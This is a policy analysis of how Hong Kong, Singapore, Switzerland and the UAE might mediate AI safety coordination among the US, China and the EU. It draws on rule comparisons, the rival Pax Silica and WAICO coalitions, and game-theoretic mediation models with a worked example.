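# Hong Kong, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE as intermediaries in international AI safety coordination

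## The rival AI rule systems and the four places between them

An intermediary jurisdiction is a state or territory that has relations with rival powers that they lack with each other, and uses those relations to offer them a service. Switzerland has long done this for diplomats, and Hong Kong for investors moving money in and out of mainland China. A similar service might help with the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The European Union builds few, but it regulates a market that most large developers want to sell in. The United States, China and the EU govern AI by different rules and distrust one another, but Hong Kong, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) do business with all three.

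In December 2025, Singapore signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI. China then invited it to join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. When a member of parliament asked how the government planned to position itself between the two, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied on 9 September that it would consider the invitation alongside its other engagements. The minister added that Singapore holds a Cyber Dialogue with the US and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China.

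Two months later Singapore signed another US-led text, the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Officials from nine other countries, including the UAE, also signed (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*). By signing, Singapore therefore joined American work on protecting chips and related technology without adopting a new chip rule.

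A government in this position could carry a warning or a draft agreement from one side to the other. A company from either side could also use Singapore to reach chips or customers that some government's rules prohibit. How often each happens depends first on the rules.

### Three ways of governing advanced AI

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier models. Some states, including California, have passed binding laws, but the federal government's main instrument for developers is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in a November note. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams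 and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The binding part of US federal policy is directed abroad. Export controls require a government licence before a sensitive item goes to a given country or user, and since October 2022 the US has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips from China. American officials have also campaigned abroad against strict AI law. At a United Nations dialogue in July 2026 they argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A month earlier the State Department had published a declaration in which nearly three dozen countries commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

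China's AI rules apply mainly to services offered to the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if their service could sway public opinion. The 2023 measures don't cover a model that a company uses only in-house, however capable it is. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Much of this regulation concerns speech, and Singer (2024) notes in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that the generative AI rules require content to reflect core socialist values. Singer also points to the Communist Party's 2024 Third Plenum decision, a planning document that called for a regulatory body for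 AI safety and linked the issue to national security.

The European Union's general AI statute, the AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. All these duties date from August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It may evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to developers outside the EU, such as those in San Francisco or Hangzhou, if they place a model on the EU market.

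Countries' approaches to regulating AI do not match their political alignments. A World Trade Organization report publicised by Singapore's Economic Development Board groups the US, the United Kingdom and Singapore as principles-based regulators, which rely on non-binding principles and technical standards. It classes China, Brazil and the EU as rules-based. The classification is coarse because it leaves out export controls, the strictest binding rules the US has in this field. But it does explain why a country can be close to the US on regulation and still sell more goods to China than to anyone else.

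### Pax Silica and WAICO

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists seven founders of the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025: the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The coalition covers minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and aims to make its members less dependent on vulnerable suppliers. By August 2026, its declaration had 25 signatories.

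Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". By November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to 曹 and 孙's report of a foreign ministry briefing, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

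According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, WAICO has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states as observers. WAICO's priorities are building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. Most members have limited technical capabilities, so SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

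Neither body includes both the US and China, and neither exists chiefly to make advanced AI safe. WAICO's stated aims mention safety and risk mitigation, but its work priorities are access and development, while Pax Silica's concern supply. A country can belong to both. In July, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) listed Kazakhstan as a member of each. It also quoted Indonesia's economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, who called WAICO "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica.

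Many governments would like that to remain true. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge University examined 327 official policy documents from four international groupings and concluded that most of the world's countries reject a choice between rival AI blocs. Two things weaken this finding somewhat. Two of the groupings, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, include the US and China, so the documents are partly the rivals' own. The documents also end in 2024, before either coalition existed. Competition for members has sharpened since then. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as increasingly a focus of that competition, even as Washington and Beijing explore ways to manage the risks.

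### What safety coordination would consist of

Governments can coordinate on AI safety without merging these rule systems, which is out of reach. Even with quite different laws, they can run some of the same tests on advanced models, warn each other when something goes badly wrong, and agree on a few things no developer should do.

Shared tests are the most technical of these. Several governments have an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, though official names vary. China's arrangement is looser. *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025) describes a government-supported AI Safety and Development Network as China's equivalent. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presents the network's breadth as an advantage because every stakeholder can take part. A foreign institute that wants a single counterpart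 to agree a test with may find it a drawback. Results are comparable only if the tests use the same questions, conditions and scoring. Otherwise, a model can pass in one country and fail in another just because the methods differ.

To warn each other of serious AI incidents, governments need a shared channel, such as the one the US and China agreed on in September 2026. The channel is easy to set up, but it is difficult to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, who may report it, and what the receiving government may do with the information. An official who suspects that a warning will be used as evidence for new sanctions has a reason not to send it.

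Agreed limits are the most demanding form of coordination. Singer reports that leading Western and Chinese scientists proposed a "safety assurance framework", under which developers would stop building and deploying models that reach certain levels of risk. Such a limit is of little use if nobody can check compliance, and the scientists asked governments to fund independent research on verification. They also proposed emergency preparedness agreements, with a way to convene different countries' safety authorities.

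Singer argues that governments that do not trust each other can still do all this, because the measures are unlikely to strengthen China's offensive capabilities or expose what Western developers can do. No government wants any AI model to help terrorists with a biological weapon. The argument seems strongest for warnings. It is weaker for tests, since a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has to spell out what useful help looks like. Singer concedes part of this and wants officials to vet technical exchanges first. Fu agrees that the US and China have to work together but blames American efforts to block Chinese technology for the lack of cooperation. If officials in Beijing share that view, chip policy and safety talks will be hard to keep apart.

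### Bridges, testbeds and havens

An intermediary can help or undermine AI safety coordination in several roles. As a bridge, it carries people, messages or agreed texts between rival powers. As a testbed, it lets governments or companies try out rules, evaluations or inspections and share the results. As a haven, it gives somebody a way to escape another jurisdiction's rules. Locating an activity somewhere because its rules are weaker is called regulatory arbitrage, and a place with light rules is a haven only if somebody moves there because of them.

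A country does not have to be small or neutral to act as an intermediary. The UK invited China to its 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and, in Singer's account, acted as a bridge between Washington and Beijing. The US, China and the EU all signed the resulting declaration.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who can commit their governments. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, such as academics, former officials and company researchers. They cannot commit their governments, so they are free to explore ideas that a serving official could not voice. Track 1.5 brings officials and private experts together, often with the officials attending in a personal capacity. The Bletchley Declaration came out of Track 1, while Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. Ideas tend to start in Track 2 and matter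 only once officials take them up, so a host that wants influence has to pay attention to how ideas reach officials as well as to the meetings.

One place can hold several roles at once because the roles depend on the same assets. An American and a Chinese laboratory that want to compare safety tests on neutral ground need a place that gives visas to both teams, lets both open an office and a bank account, has courts that both trust, and has enough computing power to run the models. A Chinese company that wants to use American chips without importing them needs much the same things. It can set up a subsidiary, sign a contract with a data centre and use the chips remotely. Immigration officers and company registrars would have trouble telling these two uses apart.

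The UAE's telecommunications sector was open in this way. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes how the state-owned operator e& launched a 5G edge-computing platform with Microsoft and, a few months later, a similar one with Huawei. The paper, written after a visit in late 2024, treats the country as a "swing state" between the US and China. It also notes that others can benefit from AI chips through remote access even when the hardware is under guard. American officials pressed the Emiratis on this point, and G42, the country's leading AI company, announced that it had sold its Chinese investments and stripped Chinese equipment from its data centres. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the *Financial Times* in December 2023.

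Xiao's remark suggests that measures to close a haven can also narrow a bridge, because they cut the ties that made the place useful to both parties. The effect is not always large. A government can bar Chinese firms from renting certain chips and still host Chinese diplomats and scientists, and Emirati officials told the CSIS group that they wanted to separate from China in AI while keeping wider economic ties. But a joint test on a frontier model needs the chips and the scientists together, so chip restrictions do conflict with joint testing.

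Testbeds and havens also overlap because a government that tries out a rule often relaxes existing ones for the companies that take part. Some companies will come to learn, and others will come for the looser rules. A testbed differs from a haven in that its results reach the governments whose rules are at stake. Companies that come for the looser rules gain less if the rules they want to avoid also apply abroad. A developer that moves to Singapore to avoid the EU's AI Act still comes under it if it sells its model in Europe. Moving helps most against rules that apply only within a jurisdiction, such as China's filing requirement for services offered to the mainland public.

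### The four places compared

The table shows where the four places stand. The Pax Silica entries follow Starr's July 2026 list of 24 members. The WAICO entries follow SESEC's later list of 37, except for the invitation to Singapore, which MDDI confirmed. Each coalition has since reported one more member than its list contains. The safety institute entries refer to the international network that ten founding members launched in November 2024 to work on testing methods.

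| | Hong Kong | Singapore | Switzerland | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional status | Special administrative region of China since 1997; own courts, currency and customs territory; Beijing responsible for foreign affairs and defence | Sovereign republic since 1965 | Neutral federal state outside the EU | Federation of seven emirates, sovereign since 1971 |
| AI resources | Research universities; public supercomputing centre at Cyberport | Third in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index; own AI safety institute | ETH Zurich and EPFL; the Alps supercomputer; Apertus, an open model | State-backed capital (MGX, G42); large data centres; Falcon models |
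| Main dependence on the US | Dollar finance; US export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020 | Chips, cloud investment, defence ties | Chips; a major export market | Chips under US export licences; technology partners |
| Main dependence on China | Sovereign power; main source of trade and capital | Largest partner in goods trade | Trade, under a free trade agreement since 2014 | Top trading partner; $82 billion in non-oil trade in 2023 |
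| Main dependence on the EU | Trade and investment | Trade and digital trade agreements | Largest trading partner; access to the single market by treaty | Trade; free trade talks since 2025 |
| AI safety institute network | Not a founding member | Founding member | Not a founding member | Not a founding member |
| Pax Silica (July 2026) | No | Founding signatory | No | Member |
| WAICO (after July 2026 signing) | No seat of its own; China is a founder | Invited, undecided in September 2026 | No | No |

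Singapore is the only founding member of the network of AI safety institutes among the four, and it also belongs to the US-led Pax Silica coalition. These memberships give it more direct access to American and European testers than the others have. Its Pax Silica membership may make officials in Beijing less likely to see it as neutral ground, although China invited it to join WAICO.

The UAE quickly moved closer to the US. In December 2025 Fortune (2025) still counted it among the countries that had joined early discussions of Pax Silica without signing. Durante, an academic at the National University of Singapore, told the magazine that such countries formed an "outer ring" of contributors not yet fully aligned with the US. By July 2026 the UAE was a member. It buys its best chips from American companies but trades more with China than with any other country, so one of its two main dependencies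 favours closer ties with the US and the other favours closer ties with China.

Switzerland belongs to neither coalition, which fits its neutrality, but it is closer to the EU than that neutrality suggests. *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (Swissinfo, 2026) reported in September that the Senate had backed a new package of treaties with the EU in principle by 29 votes to 15. Days later, the Senate supported requiring both voters and cantons to approve the package, according to *Swiss Senate wants people and cantons to vote on EU deal* (Swissinfo, 2026). Any Swiss offer to mediate between the EU and the other two powers would come while Switzerland's own terms with the EU are disputed at home.

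Hong Kong differs from the other three because it is not a state. Its constitution, the Basic Law, lets it join some international bodies as "Hong Kong, China", and it has its own seat in the World Trade Organization under that name. In bodies open only to states, its officials can take part as members of China's delegation. SESEC describes WAICO as open to any state, so Hong Kong would have to take part through Beijing. Under Article 153 of the Basic Law, the central government also decides whether an agreement China has signed applies in Hong Kong, after seeking the views of the city's government. Hong Kong can still offer both sides conference rooms, courts, universities and capital, but it has no foreign policy separate from China's.

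## When an intermediary is believed

The United States and China can talk through their embassies, and in September 2026 they agreed on a direct channel for AI. An intermediary that only repeats what one of them has told it therefore adds little. It can add more if it knows something the listener doesn't, if it proposes a compromise that neither rival could suggest without looking weak, or if it has something to give or withhold. Information is the hardest of these to supply, because the listener also has to believe it.

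### What a third party can add

Research on mediation deals mostly with wars and armed crises. Zartman and Touval's *International Mediation* (1985) draws on eight case studies, including the Soviet Union's mediation between India and Pakistan in 1966 and Algeria's part in freeing the American hostages in Iran in 1981. It distinguishes three roles. A communicator carries messages and concessions between parties who dare not contact each other directly. A formulator redefines the dispute so that a solution appears. For example, Lord Carrington, the British mediator in Rhodesia, built an agreement from the white government's demand for a constitution and the guerrillas' demand for free elections. A manipulator uses its own power, as the Soviet Union did when it threatened to shift its support away from India in the UN Security Council.

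Hong Kong, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE have little power to threaten or reward Washington or Beijing, so they would mostly act as communicators and formulators. This is less of a handicap than it seems. Zartman and Touval found that a mediator's leverage comes above all from the parties' own need for a solution, which a mediator can heighten but not create. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose members are all Swiss, manages with little leverage because the humanitarian questions it handles seldom touch a government's vital interests. A common format for reporting AI incidents might be a question of that kind, unlike chip exports.

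Parties may accept a mediator that is not impartial. In 1966 Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation although Moscow was closer to India, partly because a friend of India could bring India into an agreement. Zartman and Touval call this "delivering" the closer party. The United States accepted Algeria as a mediator because Algerian officials could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader. Mediators also have their own motives. Mediating can raise the standing of small and medium-sized states, which have few other ways to do so, and some offer to mediate when others press them to take sides. Singapore, which has a seat in Pax Silica and an invitation from WAICO, has the second reason to volunteer.

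### Kydd's model of bias and credibility

A government may accept a mediator and still not believe what it says. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) starts from two attempts to persuade one side that the other would fight. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's military ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would go to war. The warning was true, but Galtieri dismissed it. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the different outcomes to the mediators' sympathies, since Haig had admitted sympathy for the British and Russia was on Serbia's side. Another scholar disputes both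 Russia's sympathy for Milošević and the importance of the invasion threat.

Kydd's model has two players who divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 already holds a share and would rather keep it than fight. Whether player 2 prefers fighting to the present division depends on how much a fight would harm it, which only player 2 knows. A mediator receives a private signal about that harm and then sends player 1 a message. The signal is right more often than wrong. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, so it matters only if it changes what player 1 does. Player 1 then proposes a new division, and player 2 either accepts it or fights.

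If player 1 knew player 2's cost of fighting, it would concede just enough to avoid a fight. Without that knowledge it has to gamble, because a smaller concession lets it keep more but raises the risk of conflict. Whatever signal the mediator has received, telling player 1 that player 2 is resolved leads to a larger concession and a lower risk of conflict. Telling player 1 that player 2 will back down has the opposite effect.

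The mediator loses something if a conflict breaks out, and may also care who gets what. Kydd measures this bias with β, the value to the mediator of each unit of the pie that goes to player 1. A mediator with β = 0 only wants to prevent a conflict, so it gains by saying "player 2 is resolved" every time, even when its signal points the other way. Player 1 can work this out, so it ignores the message.

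A mediator with a positive β does not want player 1 to concede needlessly, so it has a reason to report that player 2 will back down when it thinks so. Player 1 can therefore believe it when it reports that player 2 will fight. If β is too high, however, the mediator would urge player 1 to stand firm even when a concession would serve player 1 better. Kydd calls such a mediator "more royalist than the king". With Kydd's illustrative values, the paper's formulas put the credible range of β between about 0.78 and 1.38. A mediator with β = 1 and the same cost of conflict as player 1 has exactly player 1's preferences.

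### A worked example

The same logic applies to a simpler case, with numbers invented for illustration. Government A wants government B to accept outside tests of B's frontier models. A can make a bold demand, covering every model before release, or a modest one, covering a few. A's payoff is 0.8 if B accepts the bold demand and 0.3 if talks break down. B always accepts the modest demand, which gives A a payoff of 0.5. B is "resolved" with probability 0.4, and a resolved B rejects the bold demand.

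Without an intermediary, A expects 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 from being bold, compared with 0.50 from not being bold. So A is bold, and talks fail 40 per cent of the time.

Now a mediator has a private signal that puts the chance that B is resolved at either 10 or 90 per cent. Weighted by how often each signal occurs, these chances must average to the original 40 per cent. If the "resolved" signal comes with probability r, then 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.4, so r = 0.375 and the other signal comes 62.5 per cent of the time.

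| What A knows | How often | Chance B is resolved | A's payoff if bold | A's payoff if modest | A's best demand | Talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Always | 40% | 0.60 | 0.50 | Bold | 40% |
| Signal "not resolved" | 62.5% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 | 0.50 | Bold | 10% |
| Signal "resolved" | 37.5% | 90% | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35 | 0.50 | Modest | 0% |

Suppose the mediator only wants the talks to succeed. If A believed its reports, then truthfully reporting a "not resolved" signal would lead A to make the bold demand, and talks would fail 10 per cent of the time. Reporting "resolved" instead would lead A to make the modest demand, and talks would never fail. The mediator would therefore say "resolved" whatever it had learned. A expects this, so it still puts the chance that B is resolved at 40 per cent and makes the bold demand. Talks fail 40 per cent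 of the time, as they did without a mediator.

A mediator who shares A's interests does better by telling the truth after either signal. After "not resolved", the truth gives A 0.75 and a lie gives 0.50. After "resolved", the truth gives A 0.50 and a lie gives 0.35. A can believe such a mediator, so talks fail only when B turns out to be resolved after a "not resolved" signal, which has a probability of 0.625 × 0.10, or 6.25 per cent. A's expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.50, or about 0.66.

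The mediator only needs to share A's interests in part. Suppose it loses 1 whenever talks fail and gains β for each unit of A's payoff. After a "not resolved" signal, its expected payoff is 0.75β − 0.1 if it tells the truth and 0.5β if it lies, so it tells the truth if β is above 0.4.

The fall from 40 to 6.25 per cent depends on the set-up, and honest information can raise the risk. If B were resolved with probability 0.7, A would expect only 0.45 from a bold demand without a mediator, so it would make the modest one and talks would never fail. An honest mediator would sometimes encourage A to be bold, and talks would then fail 2.5 per cent of the time. This example also limits A to two demands. In Kydd's model player 1 can make any offer, and with the illustrative values above the average risk of conflict is 12.5 per cent with or without an honest mediator. The mediator helps player 1 target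 its concessions better, and it lowers the overall risk when its warning persuades a player to concede something instead of nothing.

### Where the mediator's knowledge comes from

Kydd assumes that the mediator has information of its own. The example would not work if the mediator had to ask B. B wants the modest demand whether or not B is resolved, so B would always tell a credible mediator that it is resolved, and the mediator would learn nothing.

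Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, prove a general version of this. If a mediator relies on what the disputants choose to tell it, they could reach any of the same outcomes by talking directly. The result holds whatever the mediator's preferences, provided each side can reject a settlement and the uncertainty concerns something only a disputant knows, such as its resolve. A mediator with its own source of information can still change the outcome. In 1990 the American envoy Robert Gates used US intelligence and war-gaming to show leaders in India and Pakistan that neither country would gain from a war.

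None of the four jurisdictions is likely to know better than American intelligence how far Beijing will go in a negotiation. But they may know other useful things first-hand, such as how a model behaved in their own tests or who is renting computing power in their data centres. The theory therefore favours intermediaries who report facts they have checked over those who report what the other side intends.

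### Building trust

Many possible AI agreements would depend more on trust than on resolve. If two governments agreed to stop developers from building a certain kind of dangerous model, each would fear that the other's developers might carry on in secret. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), a working paper that led to a 2006 journal article, models this problem. Two parties each decide whether to cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives each party 1, and mutual refusal gives each 0. If one cooperates while the other cheats, the cooperator loses *a* and the cheat gains *b*. A party is trustworthy if its *b* is at most 1, because cheating a partner who cooperates then gains it no more than cooperating would.

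Even a trustworthy party cooperates only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 to it, mutual defection 0, cooperating alone −*a*, and defecting alone *b*. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability θ, it cooperates when θ − *a*(1 − θ) is at least θ*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, θ has to be at least two-thirds. A mediator who has seen how each party behaved in earlier dealings can raise θ by vouching for the other party.

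Kydd's trust-building mediator must prefer no deal to a deal in which either side exploits the other. A mediator that only wanted cooperation would vouch for everybody, so neither side would learn anything. A mediator that favoured player 1 would encourage player 2 to cooperate even if player 1 were likely to cheat, so player 2 could not rely on it. Player 1 could still rely on it, because it would not want player 1 to be cheated. To reassure both sides, a mediator must want a moderate outcome and not fear failure so much that it would say anything to avoid it.

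Reputation can partly replace these preferences. In a repeated version of the model, the parties never again hire a mediator who vouches for a party that then cheats. A mediator who values future work may therefore stay honest despite some bias, though not if the bias is large. Kydd compares this with the private judges at medieval trade fairs, who kept records of merchants accused of wrongdoing and had strong reason to protect their own reputations. A politician close to leaving office has less reason to protect theirs. Kydd suggests that states that specialise in mediation, such as the Scandinavian countries, could have a national reputation to protect.

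The two models are compatible because they describe different tasks. When a mediator urges a concession because the other side won't back down, the listener needs to know that the mediator is on the listener's side. When a mediator vouches for both parties, each needs to know that the mediator would hate to see it cheated. A mediator who only wants a deal and is indifferent to its terms is poorly suited to either task.

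### What studies of real mediation have found

The evidence supports the point about knowledge fairly well. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes between 1937 and 1985, separating go-betweens with no independent source of information from other kinds of mediation. They found that the go-betweens had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also report results by Savun, who measured how much a mediator was likely to know from its embassies, trade and alliances with the parties. The predicted chance of success was 39.7 per cent for mediators with a high level of information and 1.4 per cent for those with none. But embassies, trade and alliances also give a mediator interests in the outcome, so Savun's measure cannot cleanly separate knowledge from bias.

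Studies disagree about the effects of a mediator's bias. Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* cites Gelpi's research on crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that states challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was their ally. That fits the idea that mediators win concessions from the side they favour, although many of these mediators were great powers that could also apply pressure. Svensson's *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013) reviews work on internal armed conflicts from 1989 to 2003, which found that mediators who favoured the government were particularly effective at bringing about a settlement. Svensson's explanation is that governments fear rebels will exploit the recognition a deal gives them, and that a mediator on the government's side eases this fear.

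Neutral mediators also reach settlements, but these tend to have weaker terms. Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, argues that a mediator interested mainly in ending a war has an incentive to rush the agreement, even if that makes it worse. Biased mediators more often secured power-sharing, the return of civilians and security guarantees from outside powers. But they can also protect their own side too much, and those who favoured governments were more likely to produce amnesties for government forces.

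*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus, 2006) uses a similar model and a statistical analysis but reaches the opposite conclusion, that impartial mediators generally outperform biased ones. Much of the theoretical disagreement comes from definitions. Rauchhaus counts a mediator as neutral if its preferred outcome lies between the two offers on the table, while Kydd's unbiased mediator has no preferred outcome. Kydd points out in *The Honest Broker* that the two findings therefore need not conflict, and both models predict that a mediator who cares only about peace will fail.

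A mediation team can avoid choosing between the two sides by including a mediator biased toward each. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, studied mediation in civil wars between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which involved more than one mediator. Efforts with this balance of biases were more likely to produce an agreement, but only when the team was small. *Leanings and Dealings* studied civil war mediation by international organisations from 1975 to 2004 and found that organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members had no stake.

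Most of these studies of bias concern civil wars, in which rebels lack the government's legal standing and army. The US and China are equals in law and are not at war. Gelpi and Rauchhaus studied disputes between states, but their results disagree. Menninga notes that mediators tend to get the hardest disputes, which makes success rates difficult to compare. The numbers cannot be applied to AI talks, but the studies do give reason to doubt that having no ties to either side is an advantage in itself.

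### Whom each of the four could convince

Kydd's models predict that a government will follow one of the four jurisdictions' advice to make concessions only if it thinks that jurisdiction shares its interests, and that it will accept a jurisdiction's guarantee of its rival's good conduct only if the jurisdiction would lose from the rival's cheating.

Beijing is the government most likely to believe Hong Kong. If officials or scholars in Hong Kong reported that American negotiators would leave rather than drop a demand, leaders in Beijing would have little reason to suspect a trick. But Kydd observes that an adviser close to one side can have little new to tell it, so Hong Kong would need to draw on its bankers, lawyers and academics who work with Americans. Washington would give a Hong Kong official's assurance about China no more weight than China's own.

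The UAE is better placed to speak to Washington. It has moved towards the US but still trades heavily with China, so it may have useful information about China. American officials who remember G42's Chinese investments may still discount reassuring Emirati reports about Beijing. The UAE's move towards the US also gives Chinese officials reason to discount its advice to accept American terms.

Singapore comes closest to the mediator in Kydd's trust model. Cheating by the United States or China would hurt it, because it depends on American chips and Chinese trade and has to keep dealing with both countries. Its safety institute can also learn about a model without relying on what a government says about it. Singapore should therefore be more convincing when it certifies that each side has kept a technical commitment than when it tells one side to concede. Governments will not find it as convincing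 if they come to see its alignments differently.

Switzerland would be the least convincing messenger on resolve if its only visible interest were that talks succeed. Its trade and treaty ties might make it more persuasive in Brussels about what Washington or Beijing will refuse. It has also carried diplomatic messages for a long time, so it has a reputation to lose. Menninga's results suggest that a small team, such as Hong Kong academics advising Beijing and Emirati officials advising Washington, would do better than any single neutral state. It would be strong evidence against the theory if Swiss diplomats with no information of their own repeatedly won American concessions by vouching for China's resolve.

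Neutrality is much more useful to a host than to a messenger. A host has to admit both delegations, keep their discussions confidential and give neither an advantage, but it doesn't ask either to believe anything about the other. A state that wants an agreement on almost any terms has good reason to do these things well, although the same motive would ruin its credibility as a messenger. Svensson counts getting negotiations started as a success in its own right, and thinks neutral mediators may be better placed to support such early steps. In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization, and helped turn the US from Israel's supporter into a peacemaker.

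A host can still lose its reputation for neutrality while trying to be fair. When Norway mediated in Sri Lanka's civil war, it supported the Tamil Tigers' peace organisation so that the weaker party could negotiate effectively, and was seen as favouring the rebels. An intermediary hosting AI talks would face a similar difficulty if one delegation had fewer technical experts than the other and asked for help.

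## Hosting talks between governments

A host can do six things for governments that distrust each other, though few hosts do all six. It can offer a place both sides accept, admit and protect their delegates, keep the meeting secret, carry messages, help with wording, and follow up on any agreement. Good hotels and competent police are enough to provide the place and the protection, but governments also have to believe a host that carries messages.

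### Where a host's services fail

A leader who travels to a rival's capital can seem to be asking for a favour, so officials often prefer to meet in a third country. In Geneva, delegates can also work from their own offices and use their own secure communications, because nearly every state, including Iran and North Korea, keeps a mission to the UN's European headquarters there.

A venue acceptable to all sides does not guarantee that they will talk. Singapore hosts the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting of defence ministers and experts organised by a London think tank. In June 2023 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to meet the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, there. Beijing refused, partly because Li was under American sanctions, and the two men only shook hands at dinner. A year later Beijing agreed to a formal meeting in Singapore between Austin and Li's successor,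 Dong Jun.

The host must also be willing to admit every delegation. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva that December, and Arafat spoke there. Delegations on AI would probably include company engineers as well as diplomats, and the engineers' main legal problem would be export controls, which a visa does not solve. American rules treat the release of controlled technical data to a foreign national as an export, so an American engineer could need a licence to explain such data to a Chinese colleague in Geneva, just as in Beijing.

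Secrecy lets officials try out a concession before their opponents at home can attack it. But it usually means leaving out allies whose support they will need later, and those allies may object when they find out, as France did over Iran in 2013.

Switzerland's work in Iran shows that carrying messages can help hostile governments understand each other's intentions. The United States broke off relations with Iran in April 1980, during the hostage crisis, and a month later Switzerland began to represent American interests in Tehran. Swiss diplomats helped American citizens there and passed messages between the two governments. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most prominent general, and the Swiss embassy delivered a message from Washington within hours. More messages followed in both directions. On 8 January Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed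 American troops, and then both governments stopped their attacks. The Swiss had helped each government learn that the other did not want a wider war.

The same embassy had less success in May 2003, when the Swiss ambassador, Tim Guldimann, sent Washington a proposal for broad talks that Iran's leaders had supposedly approved. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later said that American officials couldn't tell which parts came from the Iranians and which from the ambassador. They did not take up the offer. Many in the Bush administration did not want to talk to Iran, so this doubt may have been a convenient reason to decline, but such doubt is more likely when a messenger also helps with the wording. A messenger also needs both sides' consent. In 2022 Russia refused a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying it did so because Switzerland had joined the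 EU's sanctions.

Hosts seldom write agreements between large states, which bring their own drafts and lawyers. A host that proposes wording on a disputed point can appear to favour whichever side likes the proposal.

A host has almost no influence over the delegations once they go home. In May 2025, American and Chinese officials agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs. By the end of the month, each government had accused the other of breaking the deal, and their officials then met in London to repair it. Switzerland could do nothing about the dispute, which concerned rare earths and chips.

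### What the hosts of nuclear talks contributed

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme under international inspection. In return the United States promised to arrange two nuclear reactors less suited to making bomb material, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

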